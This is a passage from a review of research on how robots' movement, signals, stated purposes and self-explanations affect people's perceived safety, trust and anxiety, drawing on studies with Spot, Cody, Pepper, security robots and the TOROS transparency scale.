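Ikeda, Higger and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, measured something close to perceived threat. In an online study, 166 people watched videos of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, coming round a corner and passing a person in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. In the best version, Spot kept to the right, walked at 0.5 metres per second and pointed its arm along its intended path. The researchers chose the arm gesture because Spot has no face and people can find lights hard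 to interpret.

The other three videos each changed one feature, so that the robot walked down the middle, moved at up to 1.3 metres per second or did not point. Participants then rated how anxious, afraid, unsafe, in danger and likely to be harmed they would feel if they were the person in the video.

Participants said they would feel slightly less safe when the robot did not point. The test statistic, which compares a difference with the random variation in the ratings, was 2.7 for pointing, just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. It was 10.8 for speed and 14.5 for keeping to the right. A robot that clearly shows where it is going may therefore still make people feel unsafe if it moves too fast or doesn't keep to the right.

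Participants valued the pointing more when they ranked the videos by how well the robot navigated. They ranked the version without pointing about as low as the fast version, although the fast robot made them feel much less safe. People can apparently see a clear signal as part of good navigation without relying on it much to judge danger.

Participants had seen an introductory video in which Spot pointed where it was going, so they may have noticed the gesture's absence more than someone new to the robot would. Walking down the middle of a narrow corridor also brings a robot closer to the person it is passing, so some of the effect that Ikeda and colleagues attribute to manners may be due to distance. They did not measure trust.

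### Dominant and submissive walking styles

A robot's style of walking can affect how safe people feel even if it doesn't indicate the robot's route. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) programmed the robot Spot to walk in two styles: a dominant trot with its legs extended and arm raised, and a submissive crawl with its legs bent and arm pulled in. Twenty-one people each met the robot 32 times, 16 times head-on in a corridor and 16 times where two paths crossed.

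Perceived safety averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale for the submissive style and 3.2 for the dominant one. Eleven participants described the dominant robot more negatively, using words such as intimidating, scary or rude. In the photographs that Stein and colleagues used, posture had no clear effect on how threatening Nao seemed. The robot in the dominant and submissive conditions was larger and walked towards people in a narrow space, and its gait changed along with its posture.

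The difference appeared only in what people said. In the corridor, they kept about the same distance from both versions of the robot, and neither clearly took longer to pass. The corridor was only 1.2 metres wide, which left them little room to show a preference, and the researchers had told them not to collide with the robot. The study did not measure trust.

One participant thought the crouching robot was more cautious and would detect people in time. But the robot had the same maximum speed and kept the same margin around obstacles whether or not it crouched. Another participant thought the crouch made it look like an animal stalking its prey, and felt it might pounce. Designers who use posture to make a robot look harmless can't be sure everyone will interpret it the same way.

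Participants who had encountered Spot in person before the study rated it slightly less safe (3.3) than those who knew it only from photographs or videos (3.5). The researchers had expected the opposite. They did not assign participants to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But some participants said particular movements had made them less confident, such as a stumble while turning or a sudden change of height at the last moment.

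### Smoothness and stopping

Speed and distance affect people's comfort in more direct ways. *But where are you going* cites experiments in which faster robots made people more anxious, especially when the robots were close. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had volunteers meet a mobile robot one at a time and found moderate correlations between comfort and most measures of movement. They used two of these measures to predict comfort: the shortest distance between the person and the robot, and the projected time until they would collide. Neither measures how well people understand the robot's goal.

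Smooth movement may partly make up for speed. In one set of trials in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), people disliked the robot's speed but still rated their overall comfort fairly high. A person steered the robot remotely, and the researchers think its smooth movement explains the rating.

Stopping is often the safest thing a robot can do, but it can make people uneasy. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants took a robot's stop as a sign of hesitation and reported more discomfort. Once the robot stops, people can no longer use its movement to infer what it will do next. One of Hashimoto and colleagues' participants similarly complained that Spot seemed unpredictable because it sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking.

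*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty increases. If movement alone doesn't make clear who should go first, the robot should explicitly give way or ask. A nurse with her hands full would then know that the robot had stopped to let her through rather than broken down.

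## Announcing an action and stating its purpose

A robot that has stopped in front of a nurse could announce what will happen next by saying "After you", or state its purpose by saying that it is taking medicines to bed four. The announcement helps her decide where to walk, while the purpose helps her decide whether she wants the robot there. People can know one without the other. A patient may know that a mechanical arm is about to touch her but not why, or know that it is there to wash her but not when it will start.

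### Arrows, lights and words

A robot's movement can hint at its next action, but engineers can also add explicit signals. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths*, by Han, Parrillo and colleagues, describes hardware and software for projecting a robot's planned path onto the floor, where everyone nearby can see exactly which strip the robot will use. Flashing lights are simpler and can work like a car's indicators, but they usually show only a direction, and people have to know what they mean.

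Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of the room, usually through a headset. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) uses it to display mobile robots, and argues that augmented reality and projection can show a robot's intent more clearly than lights, sounds or gaze. Headsets may suit warehouse workers, but requiring every patient in a hospital corridor to wear one would be impractical.

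In *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?*, Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos (2021) compared projected arrows with flashing lights by showing 229 online participants videos of a moving robot. Participants found the arrows more socially acceptable than the lights in most situations, and they did not find it acceptable for the robot to give no signal. Social acceptability is different from trust or threat, because someone may think a robot ought to signal, as a driver ought to, without being afraid of one that doesn't.

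*Do Robots Need Body Language?* compared a wider range of signals and did ask about trust. Its 210 participants watched videos of the robot Spot turning, setting off, passing someone or meeting someone at a crosswalk. The robot signalled with its body, lights, speech or written words, or gave no signal. Participants then predicted its next action from six options.

Without a signal, people chose the right answer about 14 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had picked at random. Accuracy was about 44 per cent with body movements, 58 per cent with lights, 82 per cent with speech and 88 per cent with text. The speech and text results are less impressive because the robot spoke or displayed phrases such as "turning left" and one of the options was "turn left". Body movements tripled accuracy but made people slightly less confident in their answers.

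Trust changed much less than understanding. It averaged about 4.5 out of 7 without a signal and just over 5 with speech or text, and the differences between signals could be due to chance. A signal could make people about six times as likely to predict correctly what the robot would do, without clearly increasing their trust in it to move safely around people. However, they were watching videos, so a wrong guess put nobody in danger.

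### Notice before a robot arm moves

Some engineers have used advance notice specifically to make robots less threatening. Ikeura, Mizutani and Kawakita (2001), in *Previous notice method of robotic arm motion for suppressing threat to human*, attached small lights to the end of a robot arm and lit them to announce its movements. Hagiwara, Ikeura and colleagues (2003) continued the work in a paper with the same title, aimed at medical and welfare robots.

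In 2010, Arai and colleagues studied people's bodily responses to factory robots, along with the robots' speed and distance. As summarised in *Does it Feel Safer?* (Renz, Dargahi Nobari and colleagues, 2024), Arai's team recommended that a robot stay more than two metres from people, approach them at less than half a metre per second, and notify them of its movements to reduce mental strain. Mental strain is closer to perceived threat than to trust, although hard work can also cause it. A hospital robot can't stay two metres from a patient in a narrow corridor, so it would have to rely more on low speed and advance notice.

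An experiment by Renz and colleagues suggests where such notice might be useful. Twenty male students assembled wooden toys while a robot arm worked nearby or brought them parts. One version of the arm stopped only if it hit something. Another steered around the person's current position, and a third also predicted where the person would move over the next 0.4 seconds. Students reported a clearly lower workload on a questionnaire with the second version than with the first. The third version did not clearly lower it, although the difference between the second and third could be due to chance.

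Renz and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to understand an arm that dodged positions they had not yet moved into. If so, a more cautious robot may seem more erratic because people can't see what it is avoiding. A light or a projected path could help by showing where the arm is going, but the experiment included neither.

Knowing the limits of a robot's movement may also reassure people. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) reports a hands-on test of a robot arm that people directed with their eyes. One participant commented that the arm was "less intimidating/scary" once you knew where it would stop, and another felt reassured on noticing that it did not reach over the table. These are individual remarks, and nobody compared them with the reactions of people who lacked the information. But an announcement such as "I am moving left" covers only the next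 few seconds, so people may still worry about what the arm will do later. Telling them that it cannot pass the edge of the table addresses that worry because the limit applies to every movement.

The timing of a notice probably matters too. *SRL Proxemics* (2026) studied supernumerary robotic limbs, which are extra mechanical arms that a person wears. People perceived the most risk, and their skin conductance rose, when a limb moved into the space near their body, not while it was doing its task. A patient may therefore need a warning that an arm is approaching more than an explanation of what it does once it arrives.

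More information can also make people more stressed. Kato and Arai found in *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators* that adding voice guidance and an optical pointer to written instructions increased mental stress in robot-assisted assembly. The guidance seems to have been about the worker's own task rather than the robot's next movement, so the finding is only indirect evidence about advance notice. Still, a voice can disrupt someone's concentration even if the information is useful.

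### Showing that the robot has noticed someone

People near a robot may care more about whether it has detected them than about where it is heading. *Seeing Thru Walls* cites a study in which people were more comfortable when a robot kept eye contact with them than when it looked towards its goal. Looking at the goal gives more information about the route, but eye contact suggests that the robot has detected the person. Eye contact is not always the better signal, though. In another study the paper cites, people passing a robot were more comfortable when it used indicator lights than when it used gaze.

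Amazon's warehouse workers asked for both kinds of information. *But where are you going* draws on a focus group, a shift one researcher spent moving carts, and three small studies in which workers walked near robots or acted out encounters with them. In one study, 16 people followed and approached a robot that used strips of lights as turn signals. Some recognised the lights as similar to a car's indicators and relied on them, while others did not realise what they were for. One suggested adding brake lights and "a real turn signal".

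Workers who walked among Amazon's Proteus robots, which carry carts, each paid attention to the signals that made sense to them, such as the robot's movement, lights, sounds or animated eyes. But they felt uncomfortable not knowing what all the signals meant. So signals intended to reduce uncertainty can add to it. The workers wanted training as well as robots that were easier to understand.

The researchers then asked 20 workers and managers to play the parts of robots and people. Those playing robots used blinkers or waved to show which side they would pass on. None of them turned early to make their route obvious, as a robot with legible motion would. One participant proposed a sign on each robot's back showing its destination. Many wanted a robot to show that it had noticed them, for example by beeping or stopping briefly, and said this would help them feel safer, at least at first.

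The researchers had not yet tested the behaviours that workers thought would make them feel safer. The paper warns that people may dislike these behaviours once they experience them. For example, a robot that beeped at every worker it passed could become very annoying over an eight-hour shift. Brief stops are also ambiguous. When a robot halted for no apparent reason, one worker concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, without knowing whether it could detect people.

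San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025), in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, tested what happens when people can see what a robot has understood. Twenty-four people built small structures out of blocks with a robot arm. They had the pillars, and the arm had the bridges and triangles. To ask for a block, a participant looked at it, and an augmented-reality headset tracked their gaze. Everyone tried three versions:

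- With the least information, the headset played a sound once the system had identified a block.
- With more information, it also displayed the block's name and a picture of it.
- With confirmation, it displayed the same information, and the arm fetched a block only after the participant had accepted the choice.

People rated their understanding of the situation at 5.3 with the sound alone, 6.7 with the picture and 6.3 with confirmation. In later interviews, 17 of the 24 participants expressed mistrust of the sound-only version. One said, "I don't feel safe, because I do not trust the system". This person felt unsafe because they doubted that the arm would act on the right instruction.

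San Martin and colleagues conclude that people's trust depended on how well they could understand the robot's intentions and actions. The evidence comes from interviews, since the study had no questionnaire on trust or perceived safety. Participants had also just used all three versions, which may have made the simplest one seem worse by comparison. The picture showed which block the system had identified, not the path the arm would take, so being able to check that the robot had understood them correctly seems to have reassured people.

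Confirmation let people veto an action as well as know about it beforehand. It also slowed them down, to about 16 seconds between blocks compared with 11 for the picture alone. Ten participants thought it unnecessary for this task, but 18 favoured it as a safety measure for hazardous work. That hazard was hypothetical, because the arm in the study moved slowly and an observer stood by with an emergency stop button. Their answers fit the earlier finding that people feel more threatened by robots that can disregard commands.

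### A robot that wiped people's arms

Even when a robot clearly announces an action, the person may not want it. Researchers tested this with Cody, a roughly human-sized robot with two arms and no face. They told 56 students aged 18 to 29 that Cody was a robotic nurse that would mimic nursing tasks. The students did not know that it would touch them. One at a time, they lay on a bed in a simulated hospital room.

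The robot Cody lowered a flat, towel-covered hand onto the participant's forearm, wiped about 14 centimetres in one direction and back, and withdrew. The descent, the wipe and the withdrawal took about seven seconds each. Cody made the same movements for everyone, and the researchers varied only what it said and when.

The robot told half the participants that it was rubbing their arm to clean it. It told the other half, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well", which suggested that the touch was meant to comfort them. Within each half, the robot spoke to some people before touching them and to the others afterwards, making four groups of 14. The researchers excluded six more people who misinterpreted why the robot touched them.

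People reacted better to being cleaned than to being comforted. Ten of the 28 people who heard the comforting words agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning groups. People also rated the comforting touch as less necessary, at 2.9 out of 7 compared with 4.8 for cleaning. The cleaning groups reported less arousal, more enjoyment and more willingness to let the robot touch them again, but these three differences were less certain because the researchers had made nine comparisons.

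The experiment did not use a trust scale. If trust is defined as willingness to be vulnerable, willingness to be touched again is a close measure of it, and the stated purpose probably affected that willingness. Yet all 56 people let the robot wipe their arm a second time, including the eleven who would have preferred it not to touch them. The nine measures used to compare the two purposes did not include fear, so the result is best described as a difference in how welcome the touch was.

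The researchers had expected people to react better if the robot spoke first, but nine of the eleven measures used to test this moved in the opposite direction. Most clearly, people reported more arousal when the robot spoke before touching them. They also reported less positive feeling and a stronger preference not to be touched, though these differences were less certain. The robot's timing made no clear difference to how scared they were.

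Skin conductance helps explain what happened. The researchers had usable recordings from 40 people and rescaled each person's readings from 0 to 1. The table shows the average rise during each part of the encounter.

| Part of the encounter | Robot spoke before touching | Robot spoke after touching |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Arm reaching out | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Wiping | 0.28 (cleaning), 0.36 (comforting) | 0.32 |

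The robot's first action raised people's arousal, whether it spoke or moved its arm, and the second had little effect. Speaking first therefore seems to have triggered the initial reaction earlier instead of preventing it. It also did not clearly reduce the response to the wipe, which raised arousal by a similar amount in every group.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the voice startled people after a long silence, while the slow reach of the arm was a gentler warning. Several participants' comments support this, including one about the robot's "thundering voice". The researchers also consider that people may have been more comfortable when the purpose was still ambiguous, or that speech may have made the robot seem more like a person. But 11 people who had received no spoken warning said they would have liked one.

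The early speech was also not always a warning. In the cleaning group, the robot said it was about to rub the person's arm, but in the comforting group it said only that everything would be all right. Half the people who heard the robot speak first therefore heard an unexplained reassurance from a machine that had been silent until then. The experiment provides fairly weak evidence against telling patients what a robot is about to do, and better evidence that a loud, sudden announcement is a bad way to do it.

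The timing also limits what the experiment shows about purpose. People who heard the robot speak afterwards did not know why it was touching them until it had finished, so the explanation could affect only how they looked back on the experience. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the stated purpose depended on when the robot spoke, but with 14 people in each group, they could easily have missed such a difference.

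### Robots that guard a door

The stakes are higher when a robot can use force. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people a two-minute video of a security robot at a checkpoint. The robot checked three visitors' badges and let two through. The third visitor looked confused and came closer to scan his badge again. The robot gave a final warning, then drove him away with a high-intensity strobe light.

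Before watching, participants read what the robot was for and that it might use a non-lethal weapon after a warning, so they had no reason to be puzzled by its job or next action. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did and rated it more trustworthy. Gallimore and colleagues did not vary what people were told about the robot's intentions, so this study can't show whether those intentions mattered.

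Lyons and colleagues did vary the robot's stated intent in two other experiments with security robots. In the first, with 320 people, stated intent affected how trustworthy the robot seemed, while the robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy it seemed and how much people trusted it. People may therefore revise their opinion of a robot's character when they learn its purpose and still hesitate to rely on it.

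In the second experiment, the 340 participants trusted a robot more if its stated intent was benevolent than if it was to protect itself. The effect depended on how much authority the robot had to make decisions, and seemed strongest when it had some discretion. This makes sense because whom a guard wants to protect may greatly affect what he does if he can choose when to use force, but not if he must follow a fixed rule.

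These experiments studied trust, not threat. A benevolent robot with a strobe light could still frighten a visitor who feared being mistaken for an intruder. The participants in Gallimore and colleagues' study were also onlookers, and a person who had forgotten their badge might take less comfort from hearing that the robot meant well.

### Asking for help with a lift

Stating a purpose can also fail to help because people need to know something else. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, studied a robot that guides visitors around a building but cannot press lift buttons. They showed 364 people a 90-second video in which the robot asked a visitor to press them.

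The researchers varied what the robot added to its requests. In some videos it stated its intentions, for example by asking the visitor to press the button "to call the lift". In others it stated its limitations, saying that it couldn't quite reach. Some participants heard both kinds of statement and some heard neither.

Hearing about the limitations made the situation much clearer. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated its ambiguity at 1.9 on average when the robot mentioned its limitations, compared with 3.5 when it did not. They also liked the robot more (3.8 compared with 3.2 out of 5) and were slightly more willing to use it (4.6 compared with 4.3 out of 7). Stated intentions made people like the robot a little more but did not clearly affect their willingness to use it. When the robot stated only its intentions, people found the situation more ambiguous than when it added nothing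 (3.7 compared with 3.3).

Neither kind of statement clearly changed trust in the robot's competence or trust in its honesty and loyalty, which Cameron and colleagues measured separately. These correspond roughly to performance trust and moral trust. The researchers did not measure threat. Despite the paper's title, they also did not observe whether anyone helped the robot, because the visitor in the video always pressed the button.

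One likely reason for the result is that viewers already knew why people press lift buttons, but not why a robot that could find its way around a building needed somebody else to do it. Only the stated limitation, not the stated intention, explained this. However, the robot was also friendlier when it talked about its limitations, saying, for instance, that it was a good thing the visitor was there. This friendliness may account for some of the liking, and a mediation analysis linked liking, but not ambiguity, to people's willingness to use the robot.

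### Purposes that people accept and believe

In the experiments with Cody and the security robots, people's reactions depended on the robot's purpose, not just on whether they knew it. Cleaning and comforting are both harmless, and the students understood which one the robot intended, but more of them objected to the comforting. One participant could imagine a robot performing tasks but not necessarily giving emotional support. Knowing a robot's intention can reassure people only if they find the intention acceptable, and they may not accept some intentions from a machine that they would accept from a nurse.

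They also have to believe it. Cody's comforting words may have failed partly because participants doubted them, since the robot had no way of knowing that everything would be all right. The researchers checked whether participants had understood the purpose of the touch, but not whether they had found it convincing, so the experiment can't distinguish disbelief from dislike.

People can check an announced action much more easily than a stated purpose. If a ward robot signals left and then turns left, a patient knows within seconds that the signal was accurate. If it says it is there for her benefit, she can't confirm that by watching it move.

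A sceptical patient therefore needs evidence from the people responsible for the robot. The hospital could let her see what the robot records, name someone who answers for it, and allow her to refuse its help without losing her place in the queue for a nurse. Researchers could test whether believing the robot's stated purpose matters as much as finding it acceptable by having a robot state the same purpose to everyone but giving only half of them a way to check it. They would need to measure trust and threat separately, because a patient who confirmed that the robot was there to take her blood might trust it more but still feel just as threatened.

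## Explaining why the robot acted

Suppose the ward robot is talking to a patient when it turns and drives off down the corridor. She knows what it is for and can see where it is going, but not why it left in the middle of the conversation. An explanation would give her the reason for that particular action. Stange, Buschmeier and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Self-Explaining Social Robots* that people can readily interpret a robot that only answers questions or follows commands, but that a robot that acts on its own initiative needs more explanation.

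A good explanation of a robot's behaviour may raise or lower trust in it. *Explaining robot behaviour* (2020), a thesis on robots in fields such as healthcare and education, argues that explanations help people judge how much to trust a robot's decisions. If a robot leaves a patient because its software mistook her for an empty chair, an honest explanation should make her trust it less.

### Causes, goals, needs and rules

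Suppose the robot actually left to recharge. It could explain this in at least four ways:

| What the explanation cites | What the robot could say | What the patient still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | "My battery has dropped to 15 per cent." | Why that meant leaving at once |
| A goal | "I wanted to reach my charging station." | Why it couldn't wait |
| A need | "My need for energy was high." | Why that came before talking to her |
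| A rule | "I have to recharge when my battery falls below 20 per cent." | Who made the rule, and whether it has exceptions |

All four answers could be true at once. Giving a cause or a rule encourages the patient to see the robot as a machine working as its makers designed it, while giving a goal or a need encourages her to take the intentional stance. Engineers often choose goals and needs because people already tend to explain robots in those terms, though a robot that talks about its needs may seem to have more of a mind. Citing a rule makes the robot seem less lifelike and makes it clearer that somebody at the hospital decided when it should leave.

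### How a robot produces an explanation

To explain an action truthfully, a robot needs a record of how it chose that action. Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, built such a record into software for the robot Pepper. They gave it five needs: certainty, energy, social contact, relaxation and entertainment. The software stores each need as a number between 0 and 1 that rises over time, and also estimates the user's needs for contact and rest. It then predicts how each possible plan would change all these numbers and gives the plan a score:

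f(P) = Σ wᵢ · nᵢ²

Here P is a plan, nᵢ is the expected level of need i after the plan, and wᵢ is the importance of that need. The robot starts the plan with the lowest score. Squaring the levels gives one pressing need more influence than several mild ones.

Suppose only two needs matter, both with a weight of 1, and neither grows during the plan. The need for energy is 0.9 and the need for social contact is 0.5. Recharging would reduce the need for energy to 0.1, for a score of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. Carrying on the conversation would reduce the need for social contact to 0.1 but leave the need for energy at 0.9, for a score of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The robot leaves the patient and recharges because that plan has the lower score.

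When the robot chooses a behaviour, it saves that choice and the levels of its needs at that moment. If someone asks what it is doing, it puts the current action into a stored template and answers, for example, "I am driving to the charging station." If they ask why, it states its intention, and if they ask for more detail, it adds the need behind that intention. It describes the need as "high", "medium" or "existent", depending on its level.

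Even these explanations simplify the decision. The robot mentions the need that its chosen behaviour affects most, although the choice depended on all the needs together. It also can't explain much about its perception, because it recognises faces and speech with machine-learning models that the team treats as black boxes. It could report that it had not detected a face, but it couldn't explain why.

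A test in a laboratory living room revealed a more serious gap, as Pepper often failed to explain itself when asked. Eleven people spent about seven minutes each with the robot, trying to find out what it was doing and why. It recognised 16 of their 29 requests for an explanation. For nine of those 16, it had no action or goal on record, so it replied that it was doing nothing or had no goal.

People often asked these questions because the robot was driving away from them. Its dialogue software had triggered that movement directly, without adding it to the record that the explanations were based on. The robot's answer therefore matched the record but was wrong about what people had just seen. Participants rated the explanations 5.3 out of 7 for being easy to understand, but only 4.0, the neutral point, for helping them understand why the robot behaved as it did.

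Engineers can extend the record. The team later let the robot search its memory for past actions and failed plans, and LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) describe systems that can explain a predicted failure before it happens. But someone still has to make sure that everything that can move the robot is recorded.

### Explanations from language models

Large language models avoid the stiffness of templates. The robot's software gives the model a description of the situation, and the model writes an explanation to suit the question. The model usually doesn't control the robot, so its explanation depends on what the description contains.

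*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) presents an experiment on explaining a robotic guide dog's actions. A small language model from Anthropic wrote short explanations of at most 50 tokens, or word fragments. Each participant tried several versions. In one, the model received information only about obstacles. In others, it also received route information, such as turns and the end of the path. One of these included a longer history of what the robot had seen, to avoid missing obstacles. The researchers expected people to find explanations based on more information clearer and more trustworthy.

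The version without route information shows how a fluent explanation could be false. Suppose the robot turns left because the route goes left, and there is a chair on the right. A language model given information only about the chair could easily write that the robot turned to avoid it. That would sound reasonable, and a blind person relying on the robot would have no easy way to check it. When a template has nothing to report, it often produces an odd answer, such as a moving robot's statement that it is doing nothing, whereas a language model can fill the gap with a plausible reason.

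People may rate a false explanation as highly as a true one for clarity and trust, so these ratings can't show whether an explanation is true. Engineers could test it by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes. For example, if a robot guide dog turned because of a chair, it should go straight on once somebody moves the chair.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested language-model explanations of plans rather than of a physical robot's actions. They compared people's trust in a language model that produces plans with their trust in a conventional planning program. The correctness of the plans affected trust the most. The model's explanations made people better at judging the plans but had little effect on trust. There were signs that letting the model revise its plans increased trust, but it did not clearly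 improve people's judgement.

The explanations were probably the more useful of the two features for anyone who relies on a planner, even though they would have seemed a failure in a study that measured only trust.

### The TOROS scale

To find out what an explanation achieves, researchers have to measure understanding separately from trust. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed TOROS, the Transparency Of RObots Scale, for this purpose. They began with four parts of transparency: legibility, explainability, predictability and meta-understanding, their term for a person's overall picture of how the robot works. They wrote 16 statements for each part, 64 in all, and had people rate their agreement from 1 to 7.

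In the first experiment, 322 people rated a robot on all 64 statements. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer in similar ways. They expected four groups but found three, because people answered the statements about legibility and meta-understanding alike. After removing statements that didn't clearly belong to one group or nearly repeated another statement, they had 26 left:

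- Illegibility has ten statements, such as "I am confused about the robot's general objectives".
- Explainability has seven, such as "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions".
- Predictability has nine, such as "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions".

Another 901 people answered the 26 statements in English, German or Italian, which brought the total to 1,223. Sorting the statements into three groups fitted the answers better than using one, two or four groups, though the fit was weaker in German. People answering in different languages also seem to use some of the statements differently, so a higher average in one country may not reflect a real difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend reporting three scores instead of one overall transparency score.

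The illegibility score is broader than legibility as engineers define it, since it covers a robot's general functioning as well as its goals. Like the guide-dog ratings, TOROS measures whether people feel they understand a robot. Someone who believed that the guide dog had turned to avoid a chair would get a good score for understanding it, even if that belief was wrong.

### Effects on trust and anxiety

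The 322 people in the first experiment each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories set explainability, legibility and predictability separately to high or low. Participants also rated their trust in the robot and their anxiety towards it.

| What the researchers increased | Performance trust | Moral trust | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
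| Legibility | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Predictability | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |

Predictability may have affected only performance trust because knowing what a robot will do next reveals little about whether it means well. The wording of the trust scale may also have contributed to this pattern, since the researchers used the twenty-item version of Ullman and Malle's scale, which includes predictability and openness as parts of trust.

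Explanations had the largest effect on how transparent the robot seemed. They accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in overall TOROS scores, after allowing for the other influences, compared with 8 per cent for predictability and 3 per cent for legibility. Explanations even had more effect on how predictable people thought the robot was (12 per cent) than the changes meant to make it predictable did (7 per cent). A person who learns that a robot needs to recharge, for example, can also guess where it will go and what it will do there.

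None of the three changes clearly affected anxiety. But a picture of a robot going to recharge is unlikely to make anyone nervous, so there was little anxiety to reduce.

The second experiment showed 901 people videos of Pepper based on the same scenario. Participants saw the robot behave with either high or low transparency, and this time the researchers changed explainability, legibility and predictability together. Participants trusted the more transparent robot more, and it caused them less anxiety.

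| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Chance that a random viewer of the transparent robot had the better score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 0.73 higher | 70% |
| Moral trust | 0.38 higher | 61% |
| Anxiety | 0.30 lower | 58% |

The last column compares one randomly chosen person from each group, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. If transparency had made no difference, the chance would be 50 per cent.

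This study is some of the best evidence that making a robot easier to understand can both raise trust and reduce unease. The researchers randomly assigned many participants to the videos and measured both outcomes. But the effect on anxiety was less than half the size of the effect on performance trust, so a designer who looked only at trust would overestimate how much calmer people felt.

The second experiment may have found an effect on anxiety because a video of a real robot makes people more nervous than a picture does. The second experiment also had nearly three times as many participants and changed explanations, legibility and predictability all at once. If each of these reduces anxiety slightly, the first experiment could easily have missed their separate effects.

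For the same reason, the second experiment can't show that explanations made people less anxious. The videos differed most in how well the robot seemed to explain itself (2.9 standard deviations), but they also differed in predictability (1.6) and illegibility (1.1). Viewers may have relaxed because they could predict what the robot would do, whether or not they knew why.

The participants were also never near the robot. They rated their general nervousness about robots of this kind, not specific fears of a collision, of losing a job or of a threat to human distinctiveness.

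### Explaining unwelcome behaviour

People mostly want explanations for surprising and unpleasant events, and a robot going to recharge is usually neither. Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, tested explanations of a robot's more surprising behaviour, some of it undesirable. They showed people videos in which the robot stated its action, gave the goal or need behind it as a reason, or did both. Every kind of explanation made people find the behaviour easier to understand and more desirable. Stating the action worked about as well as giving a reason, but doing both worked better than either alone.

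Stange and Kopp's *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* gives more detail about this experiment. Its 97 participants each watched six behaviours. The explanations made every behaviour clearly easier to understand except the one that people already understood best. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours more desirable, but had no clear effect on the desirable ones. Ease of understanding and desirability are closer to acceptance than to trust or threat, since someone may agree that a robot had a good reason to drive off and still be startled when it does.

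In *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, Stange and Kopp (2021) found that people considered a robot's undesirable behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it beforehand than when it explained it afterwards. The earlier explanation made people less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have contact with it.

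The findings on uncertainty, control and trust need confirmation because they came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. If the findings hold up, they undermine the idea that less uncertainty leads to less threat. The experiment did not measure threat directly, but a person who feels less in control near a robot is unlikely to feel safer.

One possible reason is that an advance explanation can sound as if the robot will go ahead whatever anyone thinks. A patient who hears "I am leaving now because I need energy" knows what will happen but has no say in it. An explanation given afterwards is more like an excuse, which people are used to accepting for small offences. If this is right, asking "May I go and recharge?" should work better than announcing the same plan, because the patient could refuse. The experiment compared only the timing of explanations,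 so it can't show whether this is the reason.

### Explanations and blame

An explanation can also change how people see everyone else involved. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, used observations of a hospital delivery robot to design an experiment in which people worked on a task with a robot. They varied how autonomous the robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. Later research reported by NC State University similarly found that people usually blamed the robot for an error if they believed it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it.

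When the robot in Kim and Hinds's experiment explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous. So if a ward robot took medicine to the wrong bed and explained why, people might blame the nurse less, but the explanation might not help the robot's reputation.

Kim and Hinds studied credit and blame rather than trust or threat, but their result suggests a benefit that wouldn't show up in ratings of the robot. Nurses who expect others to blame them for a robot's mistakes have a reason to be wary of it. They might feel more comfortable working with one that makes clear whose mistake it was, even if they trusted it no more than before.

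### Showing decisions as they happen

A robot can explain its actions without speaking. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared written and visual explanations from a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. Its actions are hard to understand by watching because the important part is often a push on the cap that observers can't see. The robot had learned the task from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors.

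The robot chose its movements by combining two models. One predicted the next action from the forces on its gripper, and the other planned a sequence of steps such as grasping, pushing and twisting. The researchers could explain the robot's behavior by showing people the forces, the planned steps or a short written summary of the key actions. Participants watched the robot with different explanations and rated how much they trusted it. They then watched similar attempts without explanations and predicted what the robot would do.

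Detailed real-time displays of the robot's decisions raised trust more than the written summaries did. The researchers were interested in trust that rests on good reasons, which is close to performance trust. The displays may have worked better because they let people compare the robot's plan with what its gripper did, which people reading a summary couldn't do. However, the displays also contained more information.

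Edmonds and colleagues also found that the explanations that built the most trust did not necessarily come from the parts of the software that contributed most to the robot's success. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, the robot performed best when it combined the planned steps with what its gripper sensed. A designer who wanted only to raise trust could therefore show whichever part people found convincing and leave out a part that contributed more to the robot's success.

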